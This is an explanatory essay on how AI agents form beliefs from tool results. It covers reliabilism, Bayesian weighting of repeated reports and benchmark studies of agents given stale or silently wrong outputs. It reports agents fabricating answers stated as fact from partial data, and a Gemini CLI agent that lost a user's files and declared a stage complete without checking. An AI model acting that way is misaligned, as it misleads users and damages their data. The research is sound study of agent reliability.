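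A developer can estimate a search's coverage by searching for records known to exist. If it finds 14 out of 20, the best estimate is 70%, but with so few tests the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. If a record had a 50% chance of existing before the search, an empty result would leave a 13% to 34% chance that it exists. The test records should resemble the ones the agent will look for, since a search that finds 20 famous web pages may still miss an obscure one.

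## How a tool result becomes a belief

When the shop's stock tool returns "In stock: 3", the agent may tell a customer that the shop has three kettles to sell. The tool's result is a piece of text, but the agent's statement is a claim about a warehouse. Getting from one to the other takes an inference:

1. The tool reported X.
2. The channel is reliable for X.
3. Nothing relevant has changed since the report's as-of time.
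4. Therefore X holds now.

An agent rarely writes down the second and third premises. "Belief" here means a statement the agent relies on in later steps, whether or not a language model has anything like a human state of mind.

An agent can get the first premise wrong, even though it looks the safest because the report is in the context. The agent may read more into the report than it contains. For example, "request received" doesn't mean the customer has a refund, and "available" doesn't mean there are two kettles. If the harness has condensed a long conversation, the agent may have only a summary of what the tool returned.

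A half-written file or an ignored filter makes the second premise false, even when the result is recent. The third premise must hold for the whole time since the value was true at its source, not just the time since the tool delivered it.

Small doubts about each premise add up. Suppose the agent reads results correctly 99% of the time, the channel's values are right at their as-of time 95% of the time, and there is a 90% chance that the stock hasn't changed since. The probability that all three premises hold is

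0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85

The conclusion can still be true in the other 15% of cases, but only by luck.

### The stopped clock

In *Human Knowledge* (1948), the philosopher Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock at the moment it happens to show the right time. The man's belief is true, but Russell denied that it is knowledge. The clock would have shown the same time at any other moment.

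A tool's result can be correct by coincidence. If a shop's stock feed broke yesterday, it may still return a count of three kettles today. If the shop has sold one kettle and received another since then, the agent's answer is correct, and comparing it with the shelf won't reveal that the feed is broken.

Business facts often change slowly, so a tool stuck on one answer can go unnoticed for a long time. If a shop has green kettles on 95 days out of 100, a tool that always returns "in stock" is right 95% of the time. It would probably pass a test on randomly chosen days, but its answers carry no information, because it also returns "in stock" on the five days when the shelf is empty.

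### How narrowly to describe a channel

Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) set out reliabilism, which holds, roughly, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to be able to prove that the process is reliable. The theory suits an AI agent because the agent usually can't inspect the caches and databases behind its tools.

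Goldman treated memory and reasoning differently because they start from existing beliefs. He required only that they produce mostly true beliefs when those existing beliefs are true. An agent that perfectly preserves yesterday's stock level meets this condition, but its belief about today's stock can still be false.

The tool stuck on "in stock" is awkward for reliabilism. Its answers are true 95% of the time overall, but never on days when the shelf is empty. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman turned this kind of problem into a general objection in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process that produces her belief is an example of vision, but also of vision in good light, of identifying trees by sight, and so on. These types have different success rates, so reliabilism needs a rule for choosing among them.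 Conee and Feldman argued that nobody had found a satisfactory one.

The same problem arises for any tool. Suppose the shop checks a week of its agent's tool calls against what was true at the time:

| Description of the channel | Calls | Correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the agent's tools | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |
| Stock lookups | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Stock lookups within 2 seconds of selling the same item | 50 | 10 | 20% |
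| This one lookup | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0% or 100% |

A single lookup just after a sale fits all four descriptions. The agent's belief looks very safe under the broadest one, but under the narrowest, its safety depends only on whether this result was right, which is what the agent needs to find out.

Mark Heller argued in 1995 that context settles how narrowly to describe a process, but Conee and Feldman were not persuaded. A developer has an easier problem than a philosopher, because the description only has to be good enough for a particular decision. The developer can group the calls by known causes of error, such as replication lag, and stop dividing them when a group would have too few calls to give a useful estimate. Fifty calls are enough here, because with 10 correct, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 11% to 33%, far below 95%. A channel is therefore reliable only for a particular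 kind of fact and under particular conditions.

### What a second report adds

Bayes' rule applies to positive reports as well as to empty search results. Suppose the probability that the kettle is in stock is 0.5 before the agent checks. A "90% reliable" channel here means one that reports "in stock" 90% of the time when the kettle is there and 10% of the time when it isn't.

The "in stock" report is nine times more likely if the kettle is in stock than if it is not, so it multiplies the odds by nine. Even odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. If a second, independent channel of the same quality also returns "in stock", the odds become 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.988.

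But suppose the second call returns the first answer from a cache. The cache would repeat "in stock" whether or not the kettle was there, so the second report, like any later one, multiplies the odds by one and leaves the probability at 0.90. An agent that treated three of these reports as independent would calculate odds of 729 to 1 and put its chance of error at about 1 in 730, when the real chance is 1 in 10.

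Often the agent can't tell whether a second call reached the source. The calculation can include this doubt. If there is a 50% chance that the reply came from the cache, the probability of a second "in stock" is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

if the kettle is there, and

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

if it isn't. The second report therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7.

| Source of the second "in stock" | Odds | Probability |
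|---|---|---|
| Independent channel | 81 to 1 | 0.988 |
| 50% chance of the same cache | 15.5 to 1 | 0.940 |
| 90% chance of the same cache | 9.8 to 1 | 0.907 |
| Certainly the same cache | 9 to 1 | 0.900 |

As with empty results, the starting probability matters. If the shop has a rare item in stock one day in 100, one report from the 90% reliable channel raises the probability to just 0.08, and a second independent report raises it to 0.45.

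By the same calculation, a report from the stuck tool leaves the probability at 0.95, where it was before the agent asked.

Two reports that disagree can both be right if they describe different times. If one channel shows 3 kettles as of 10:00 and another shows none as of 11:00, the stock may have changed in between, and the agent should generally prefer the later report. Without as-of times, the agent can't tell a change in the stock from an error in one of the channels.

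These calculations are a standard for judging an agent's conclusions. They don't describe what happens inside a language model.

### The Gemini CLI incident

In July 2025, an agent apparently acted on a false belief about a folder and lost a user's files. Anuraag Gupta, who works for the cybersecurity company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent for working with code and files. Slashdot quotes him describing himself as a "curious product manager", not a developer. He asked the agent to rename its working folder and move the files in it to a folder named "anuraag_xyz project".

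According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the agent recognised that it couldn't rename the folder it was in, so it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, and went on as if the folder existed. The user, Gupta, later found neither the folder nor his files.

Vanlightly's *Remediation*, an essay on how agents recover from mistakes, describes how, after the file moves, the agent listed the original folder, saw no files, and declared this stage of the work complete. But the original folder would have been empty whether the files had moved safely or been destroyed. Listing the new folder would have shown which had happened.

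The accounts of the incident mix several kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to create a folder and then moved the files | A transcript that Gupta published |
| Windows never created the folder | Gupta's reconstruction, after searches failed to find it |
| Each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before | Gupta's reconstruction, which he wrote with the help of AI |
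| The attempt to create the folder "likely failed silently" | The model's statement about its own work |

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to Gupta's bug report and to a "purported record" of the full conversation. Its summary also contains qualifiers such as "reportedly" and "allegedly".

The third claim is the most doubtful. According to WinBuzzer, Gupta's analysis was that the Windows `move` command renames a file when the destination folder doesn't exist, so each file would have replaced the previous one until only the last was left. But in a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, one commenter quotes Gupta as writing that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works. Another points out that the last file should have survived under the new name, but the output showed no such file. A third says Windows refuses to move several files to a single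 file name.

The Windows help text, as reproduced on the developer site CodeProject, mentions renaming during a move only for a single file. Microsoft also says that `move` asks for confirmation by default before it overwrites a file, although a commenter on Hacker News says it doesn't ask when it runs from a batch file, a stored list of commands. So it is unclear exactly how Gupta lost his files.

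The model's own explanation is weak evidence too. After its searches had found nothing, it told Gupta, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically", and accused itself of "gross incompetence". Its use of the word "likely" suggests that it was guessing why the folder was missing. One Hacker News commenter argues that such explanations can still be useful, because a model can read a long record faster than a person. Another replies that the model will produce something plausible whatever happened.

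The agent's mistake depends on whether the failure was silent. If `mkdir` returned an error that the agent could read, the agent was wrong about the first premise, because the tool never reported success. If the harness returned a misleading success message, the second premise was false, because the channel was unreliable. Gupta blames the lack of a check that the folder existed. Such a check would have helped in both cases.

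Two later cases also involved mistakes about what an agent was deleting. Fortune (2026) reported that a setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation of a user named Grigorev to confuse his live system with duplicates that were safe to delete, and the live system was erased. Grigorev eventually restored his data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux's explanation of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files in OpenAI's Codex. In the most common case, the agent had full access to the computer and no sandbox. It tried to point `HOME`, the setting that identifies the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real one by mistake.

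### When an observation outlives its truth

Gupta's agent apparently acted on its false belief almost immediately. A belief can also start out true and become false while it sits in the context. Suppose the shop's agent reads a stock of 3 at 10:00 and writes in its plan that Leeds can fill a customer's order. At 11:00 it reads a stock of 0. This contradicts the earlier reading, but the plan doesn't include the stock number, so the agent may not update it.

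Long-term memory can carry the mistake into other conversations, because the harness saves notes outside the context and adds them to later sessions. A note such as "Leeds can supply green kettles" may be all that remains of a stock reading from last month. If the harness saved the note without its as-of time and source, a later agent has no good way to judge whether to trust it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, propose recording which memories depend on which others. In their example, an agent has chosen a hotel and then learns it is sold out on the relevant date. Their system marks the old record as superseded, marks a claim based on it as needing verification, and keeps the earlier decision only as history. It deletes nothing, because a user may later ask what the agent believed at the time.

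The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when those reasons no longer held. Wang and colleagues tested their version on 300 questions. Without the step that passes changes on to dependent memories, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also gave the system the links between memories in advance, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could work out for itself which conclusions depend on an old tool result.

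The word "stale" has another meaning in some research on context. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use it for any tool result from before the last five turns. Their system replaces these results, except error messages, with placeholders to save space. They note that an old result may still be relevant. Under their definition, a stock level read ten turns ago is stale even if it is still correct, while one from the latest read is not stale even if the stock has since changed. Masking raised accuracy by up to 11.7 percentage points and sometimes lowered it, but these figures measure the effect of removing old text, not false text.

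### Whether agents notice outdated memories

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that something a user said earlier is no longer true. The researchers wrote 400 scenarios with the help of language models, and human experts reviewed them. In each one, a later remark undermines an earlier one without openly contradicting it. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The two remarks appear among unrelated conversations that can bring the total to 150,000 tokens.

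Half of each model's score came from changes to a single fact, such as a move from Seattle to Portland. The other half came from indirect changes, such as the effect of a broken leg on a cycling routine. Chao and colleagues asked three kinds of question about each scenario, or 1,200 in total. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got these results:

| Kind of question | Example | Same fact changed | Related fact changed |
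|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Question with an outdated assumption | Can you plan maintenance for the user's daily bike rides? | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request | Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% | 55% |

Its average was 55.2%, while GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7% and most of the systems with a separate memory scored below 10%. The large drop in the second row means that a model can often identify an outdated fact when asked directly but still go along with a user who assumes it is true. At the shop, a customer might make such an assumption by asking, "Since you have three kettles in Leeds, can you hold two for me?"

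Memory systems often answered wrongly even after retrieving the newer information. One of them, LightMem, retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of the direct questions, but answered 56.1% of those questions wrongly even with the remark retrieved. When a new remark undermined an older one, LightMem often found the older entry, but it classified only 3.3% of the entries it found as needing an update.

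Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that checks whether old memories still hold as soon as new information arrives, instead of waiting for a question. It averaged 68.0% using GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% without it. Most of its advantage over Gemini came from rejecting outdated assumptions. On ordinary requests it scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini.

Some of the scenarios require debatable inferences. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in their boot, and the answer counted as correct is that they no longer live in Portland, though a careful assistant might wonder whether they were on holiday. The scores also cover only models available by May 2026.

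*STALE* tests what models say about a user's life, while *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests what agents do with remembered facts. The agents used tools in simulated customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In the hardest tasks, a user gave the agent a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund amount, and changed it in a later session. The agent then had to use the latest value in a tool call without being told it again. A program checked whether the agent completed the task.

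The study covered 23,440 sessions and compared several kinds of memory. Without any memory, agents almost never completed the tasks that depended on earlier facts. In the main comparison of three models, they got the following results on tasks with updated facts:

| Kind of memory | How it works | Success rate across models and domains |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Gives the agent every earlier conversation | 100% |
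| Summary | Rewrites a summary after each session | 80–100% |
| Fact store | Replaces an old value with the new one | 70–100% |
| Retrieval | Finds earlier passages similar in meaning to the current request | 30–95% |

Retrieval can return old and new values together with nothing to show which came later. In the initial tests, adding retrieval to the fact store made it less accurate, because retrieval brought back values that the store had already replaced. Retrieval's success rate also varied unpredictably, at 45%, 90% and 75% in three runs with the same model and the same kind of task.

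Mishra and Mishra report that agents acted on a correctly retrieved value in only 30 of 55 sessions (55%). The sample is small and covers only one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the rate is a rough estimate and shouldn't be generalized to all agents. Their automatic check also missed some cases where the agent used the value in a different format, so the true rate may be higher.

An agent can hold the right belief and still not act on it. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of one set of tasks even with the full history. It recalled the changed refund amounts but sometimes declined to pay them, because the only evidence of approval was the user's word and its own earlier messages repeating it. Mishra and Mishra consider declining arguably correct for a real business. It is also sound Bayesian reasoning, since an agent's repetition of a user's claim isn't independent evidence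 for that claim.

Both studies used facts that came from users, and in both the newer information was somewhere in the agent's history. A tool result can become outdated without any new information reaching the agent. If another customer buys the last kettle, nothing in the agent's memory changes, so even a perfect method for reconciling old and new notes would leave the old stock count in place.

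Overwriting can also go wrong when results arrive out of order. Suppose an agent reads a stock count of 2 from the main database and then a count of 3 from a replica that is a few seconds behind. A memory that always keeps the latest arrival would replace the newer value with the older one. To avoid this, the agent has to compare the values' as-of times or their positions in the database's log.

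## Experiments on agents given wrong results without an error

A defective tool result usually comes without a correction, unlike the outdated facts in the memory tests, so the agent has to notice the problem itself. Researchers study this by breaking a tool on purpose and comparing how agents behave with the broken and working versions.

### The broken calculator

Sun and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. They generated 300 arithmetic problems, each with three whole numbers and two operations, and gave five models wrong answers as the output of a calculator. They made the answers wrong by replacing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. The models were far less accurate than they were without a calculator, by up to 47%. They tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it.

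A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong helped some models a great deal. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-3.5 got 46% of the problems right without the warning and 81% with it. GPT-4 had less room to improve and went from 86% to 89%.

The models did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer. Sun and colleagues mixed in 300 correct answers for this test, so a model couldn't score well by rejecting everything. GPT-4 judged 92% of the answers correctly even without a warning. A warning led the smaller models to reject many correct answers.

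Whether a model rejected a wrong number depended more on how many characters differed from the right answer than on the size of the error. This suggests that models may miss stale results, because an old stock level of 3 and a current one of 2 differ by a single character. Arithmetic is also an easier case, because the model can check a sum by doing it itself, but it has no way to work out how many kettles are in stock in Leeds.

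### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

In a longer task, the agent has a plan to carry out while it reads each result. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. The tasks involve simulated systems for jobs such as managing files, booking travel and trading shares. Six models attempted them, one reasoning model and one ordinary model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it acts.

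Each trial had at most one fault, and every later call worked normally. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: the tool timed out, it had disappeared, or one of its inputs had been renamed. In the fourth kind, a silent failure, the call succeeded but Kraishan's program changed the result before the agent saw it, for example by moving a number up or down by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. In 226 of the 1,920 trials, the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

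A language model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model wasn't told which trials had a fault. Its judgments matched Kraishan's on 86% of the 92 trials that Kraishan also labelled by hand.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem | System ended as in a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 26.8% | 63.3% |
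| Timeout error | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| "Tool unavailable" error | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| "Unknown input" error | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents responded to 91.3% of explicit errors across all types. The 58.8% figure for wrong values is less certain because the study had only 24 tasks, and the true rate for similar tasks could be anywhere from 46% to 71%.

It also looks better than it is, since agents reported problems with 26.8% of sound results. Suppose they would have raised some unrelated problem that often in every trial. The wrong value itself then prompted a reaction in

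(0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44

of the remaining trials, compared with 0.88 for explicit errors. On that assumption, agents missed more than half of the wrong values.

The last column shows that these wrong values did almost no harm to the final state of the simulated system, but it doesn't measure other harm. If a shop's agent reads that there are five kettles in stock instead of three and tells a customer so, the stock database doesn't change, and the trial counts as a recovery. The fault also changed only the text that the agent received, so a booking tool that returned the wrong price would still have made the right booking.

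The comparison is also noisy. Models answer with some randomness, and two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so this variation could hide a modest amount of damage. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents on scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping, found that success on a single attempt overestimated reliability by 20% to 40%, which is another reason to repeat runs. It also found that simpler agent designs coped better with faults than complex ones.

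Agents that noticed a problem recovered about as often (55.6%) as those that didn't (55.7%). But this comparison mixes different faults, and agents nearly always noticed a missing tool, which was the hardest fault to recover from. Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed the problem recovered more often, though the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

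Kraishan told the two Claude models in their prompt to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. The rate at which they noticed wrong values barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. Warning models had worked much better in the broken calculator experiment, perhaps because those models had a single result to judge and no plan to carry out.

The study probably undercounts how often agents noticed problems, because an agent that spotted a problem but wrote nothing about it counted as having missed it. The study also stopped each trial after 15 tool calls, and 27% of trials reached that limit.

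### Silent ingestion

A change in the state of a system doesn't show whether the agent gave the user a false answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, compared agents' final answers with the correct ones. Their test system, RetryRealistic, has real files, databases and access permissions, and it can produce nine kinds of fault. Four models attempted 30 tasks, for a total of 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted the answers into three groups:

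| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

An honest failure is an answer such as "the data is unavailable", or no answer at all. "Fabricated" is broader here than in ordinary speech and covers any wrong or unsupported answer that the agent states as fact, including one it calculated correctly from incomplete data.

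In one example, an agent had to report total revenue. The tool returned half of the rows with no error, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750, so the answer was 34% too low. The rows were real and the agent added them correctly, but it claimed to have covered all rows without evidence that it had received them all.

Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. The agent accepts defective data when it first receives it, without retrying the call or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on it. It moves from report to belief without questioning whether the channel is reliable for this result.

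Agents fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs with partial data, compared with 15.3% of runs in which the system denied them permission to read a file. They failed honestly in 78.1% of the permission runs. Even DeepSeek-V4, which rarely fabricated answers overall, did so in 27.2% of its partial-data runs. Partial data is probably more dangerous than these rates indicate. In 84 of the 307 runs where that fault was triggered, it left the tool's output unchanged, for instance because the tool had only one row to return.

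Kaynar and colleagues argue for silent ingestion on the grounds that agents seldom repeated a call that had returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 runs with such data (91%), they repeated the call at most once. This doesn't prove that they accepted the data. An agent that noticed the problem might have gone straight to another source, which was sensible because repeating the call would have returned bad data again.

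A second experiment gives better evidence. It kept the task, the tool and the moment of the fault the same and varied only the text that the tool returned:

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

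Agents gave more correct answers when a tool returned a message that the data was unavailable than when it returned partial data. Without data, they had a reason to look for another source, and every task had one. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the message. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, fell only from 37% to 33%.

Instructing agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value reduced the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7% across all faults, but with partial data the rate rose from 38% to 40%. The instruction doesn't help an agent that mistakes half the rows of a table for the whole table, because the agent has no reason to treat its answer as invented.

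These results are for agents working without the monitor that Kaynar and colleagues also built. They conclude that the fault matters more than the model. This is true of their data, but the kind of fault accounted for only about 6% of the variation in fabrication, and the model for about 4%. Much of the rest must come from the particular task and from chance. The study had just 30 tasks, and two of its four models are from a 2024 generation.

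### Noticing, refetching and using the new value

In both of these studies, an agent encountered a fault only when it made the affected call, so different agents could meet the same fault at different points, or not at all. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *RITE*, a benchmark from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese technology company Tencent. They recorded nine automated processes from online commerce, such as recommending products or summarising a live sales broadcast. They then stopped each recording at a chosen point and let an agent carry on from there.

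Each of the 167 cases has three versions, in which the recording ends with the correct value, a plausible wrong value, or an obvious failure. For example, a tool that profiles users might wrongly return "blockchain" as the main interest of somebody who mostly watches local football, because one football video mentioned blockchain-based fan tokens. In every case, an agent can get the correct value by calling the original tool again.

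All ten models did much worse with the wrong values. They completed 72% to 83% of the tasks when the value was correct, 51% to 56% after an obvious failure, and 28% to 40% after a silent one. On average, their success rate after a silent failure was 42% of normal. Claude Opus 4.8 lost the least, falling from 77% to 40%.

An agent had to get through several steps to repair the error, and Zhang and colleagues measured where agents dropped out:

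| Step | Result with a silent wrong value |
|---|---|
| Noticed a problem and acted on it | 21% to 34% of runs, depending on the model |
| Called the original tool again | 147 of 1,575 runs, or 9% |
| Got the correct value from that call | 87 of the 147 runs |
| Completed the task after noticing and calling again | 66% of runs |

The models noticed failures less often than in Kraishan's study, partly because this study defined noticing more strictly. An agent had to identify the problem in its reasoning and then act on it, for example by consulting another tool. By this standard, the models noticed only 47% to 59% of the obvious failures.

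Agents completed about a third of the tasks despite the wrong value. A much smaller share called the original tool again, so many of the successes must have come without that repair. Harmless values don't fully explain this, because a language model judged that 146 of the 167 wrong values would change the business result, and agents kept 41% of their normal success rate on those.

In one case, an agent corrected a wrong result but still gave the wrong answer. Qwen3.6-35B had to identify the last comment in part of a live broadcast, but its record listed start and end times that were 140 seconds too late. It called the original tool again, got the correct times and used them to fetch the comments. When another tool returned no information about the stages of the broadcast, the model made up a ten-minute opening period and chose a much earlier comment, even though the correct one was still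 in its context.

In another case, GLM-5.2 had to decide whether a user was more interested in finance or in pets. The record labelled an article about shares "Pet" and "Cat". The agent looked at summaries of the user's short videos, which were about comedy, daily life and public speaking. It took the lack of finance videos as evidence that the user preferred pets, though there were no pet videos either, and recommended cat food and litter. The request mentioned the user's interest in news about CATL, a battery manufacturer, but the agent never questioned the label.

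Wrong categories like this one reduced success the most. When a category was too broad or too narrow, agents kept only 18% of their normal success rate, compared with 61% when the tool returned a similar but wrong person or product. Agents noticed wrong numbers most often, in 34% of runs. A wrong number can be implausible on its own, but "cat" is a valid category and looks wrong only when compared with other facts about the user.

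The absolute success rates may be too low, because the language model that judged whether each answer completed the task was stricter than human reviewers. In a sample of 100 runs, the majority of human reviewers accepted 89 answers, while the model accepted 69. Zhang and colleagues used the same judge for all three versions, so the gap between them is more trustworthy than the individual rates.

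*When Tools Fail* (2026) found the same gap between silent and explicit failures on ToolMaze, a benchmark in which agents can switch to other tools when one fails. Recovery rates were 37.15% lower when the tool gave no sign of the fault. Larger models recovered better, but recovery improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than general task completion did. If that pattern continues, increasing model size would be a slow way to solve the problem.

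### Whether reasoning helps

A developer worried about silent failures might choose a reasoning model, on the theory that it will examine each result more carefully. The evidence points in different directions:

| Study | Comparison | Wrong results | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Reasoning models against ordinary models from the same families | Noticed 9.3 points fewer faults | No clear difference |
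| Kaynar and colleagues | The same models with and without a written chain of thought | Fabricated 8.3 points less with it | 45.6% with it, 45.5% without |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-3.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning | Judged 70% of calculator answers correctly with it, 79% without | 46% with it, 23% without |

The first two results may be compatible. Kraishan compared pairs of different models, whose training may differ in more than reasoning. Kaynar and colleagues changed only the instructions, so the written reasoning itself more likely caused the difference they found. They also measured false final answers, while Kraishan measured whether agents visibly treated a result as a problem. A reasoning model might avoid a false answer without commenting on the fault.

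The gap Kraishan found also varied by model. It was 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, and only the Qwen result was clear in every analysis. The DeepSeek reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. All the reasoning models were limited to 2,048 tokens for thinking.

After a fault, the reasoning models were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. Kraishan suggests that reasoning may help models more with making a new plan than with checking a value. That would fit the unchanged success rates, since a new plan based on the same wrong value doesn't help much.

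When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' chain of thought, the number of correct answers barely changed, but fabrications replaced some of the honest failures, which fell from 37.1% to 28.9%. With partial data, fabrication rose from 38% to 52%. Written reasoning therefore seems to have helped agents recognise when they had no good answer, rather than helping them find one.

With the broken calculator, many of the mistakes the model made when judging results step by step came from miscopying. It left out or changed part of the problem, got a different answer and rejected a correct result. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to catch a tool's errors and to make its own.

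### Why the tests leave out stale results

Zhang and colleagues list seven kinds of silent error. The last is a value that used to be right but is now out of date, and they planted none of these in RITE. An agent could recognise such a value only from earlier readings or dated evidence, and their agents had neither.

The omission matters because stale values may be harder to notice than the ones researchers plant. The "cat" label in RITE conflicted with the interests named in the user's request, but yesterday's stock count of 3 is a real number from the right warehouse, so it conflicts with nothing. Kraishan gives a cache that returns a stale value as one reason for studying silent faults, but the experiment shifted numbers by at least 20%. If a shop raised a price by 2% last week, the old price would be off by only about 2%. The 58.8% rate of noticing may therefore be too high for stale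 results.

Researchers could label tool results with the time their data was current, include some old ones, and see whether agents fetch the data again. Two studies with a similar design keep the conversation the same but vary how much time has passed since the agent got its information.

### Whether agents look again after time has passed

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, studied whether models call a tool again when a person would want them to. If an agent checked a kettle's stock an hour ago and a customer asks about it now, the agent should check again, but it doesn't need to look up the kettle's weight again. By default, a model can't tell how much time has passed between messages, because they look the same in its context whether the gap is a minute or a month.

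Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 1,864 conversations across 76 situations, ranging from published regulations, which rarely change, to share prices, which change constantly. They made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the user's last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or call a tool first. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which people clearly agreed.

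Each model's score was the average of two rates: how often it called a tool when people wanted it to, and how often it answered directly when they didn't. A model that always calls a tool gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Telling the models directly how much time had passed made little further difference. With timestamps, most models called tools more often, even when people thought the earlier answer was still good. They also made more calls in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, as if the number of messages showed how old the earlier answer was.

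The Qwen3 models' chains of thought help explain this. Fewer than 4% contained a timestamp, and at most 16% contained words about time. The models could often answer direct questions about dates in other tests, but here they seldom considered the date unless the question raised it. Reasoning mode made little or no difference to their scores.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect either. A longer prompt with example rules helped o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models, but few of the others. Training worked better. After Cheng and colleagues trained several small open models on part of the data, the models' scores rose sharply on situations they hadn't seen.

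The study measures agreement with people's preferences, which are a reasonable but imperfect standard. People may misjudge how fast something changes, and the test doesn't record whether the old value was wrong. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not describe current models.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested newer models on a simpler problem, in which the agent has a date to compare with the current date. In one example, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the agent has notes about fasting and which documents to bring. The user comes back on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The check-up date has passed, but the record doesn't show whether the user went.

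Five models with access to a clock tool gave 940 answers to questions like this in Chinese. When the event's date had passed, the four models that showed their reasoning checked the clock in 105 of 112 cases. But in 42 of the 92 answers that a language-model judge could classify, the agent had checked the clock and still treated the event as upcoming. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, never checked the clock in these cases and nearly always treated the event as upcoming.

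Most of the failures did not come from misunderstanding the date. Su and colleagues examined 346 answers with visible reasoning, including some where the agent received the date without asking. In 116 of the 346, the reasoning stated that the event had passed, but the answer still told the user to prepare for it. This resembles the RITE case in which an agent fetched the right times but then used its own.

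The way the agent received the date made a large difference:

| What the agent received | Treated a past event as upcoming | Same cases with only the clock tool |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date in the user's message | 28 of 118 | 71 of 118 |
| The result of a clock call made in advance | 32 of 124 | 73 of 124 |
| A note that the event's date had passed | 0 of 123 | 73 of 123 |

The note in the last row gave the agent the result of the comparison. Every model could use that result, though some regularly failed to act on it when they had worked it out themselves.

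When the agents received a clock result in advance, they treated a past event as upcoming more often after a longer absence, in 30 of 93 cases after 120 days compared with 18 of 93 after 30 days. Su and colleagues suggest that the models may read "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes as if somebody had just written them.

The results varied too much between models to support a general claim that agents can't keep track of time. With only the clock tool, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the mistake in 20 of 24 cases after checking the time, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 21. All the conversations were artificial and ended with the same question about the evening, so results may differ for other requests.

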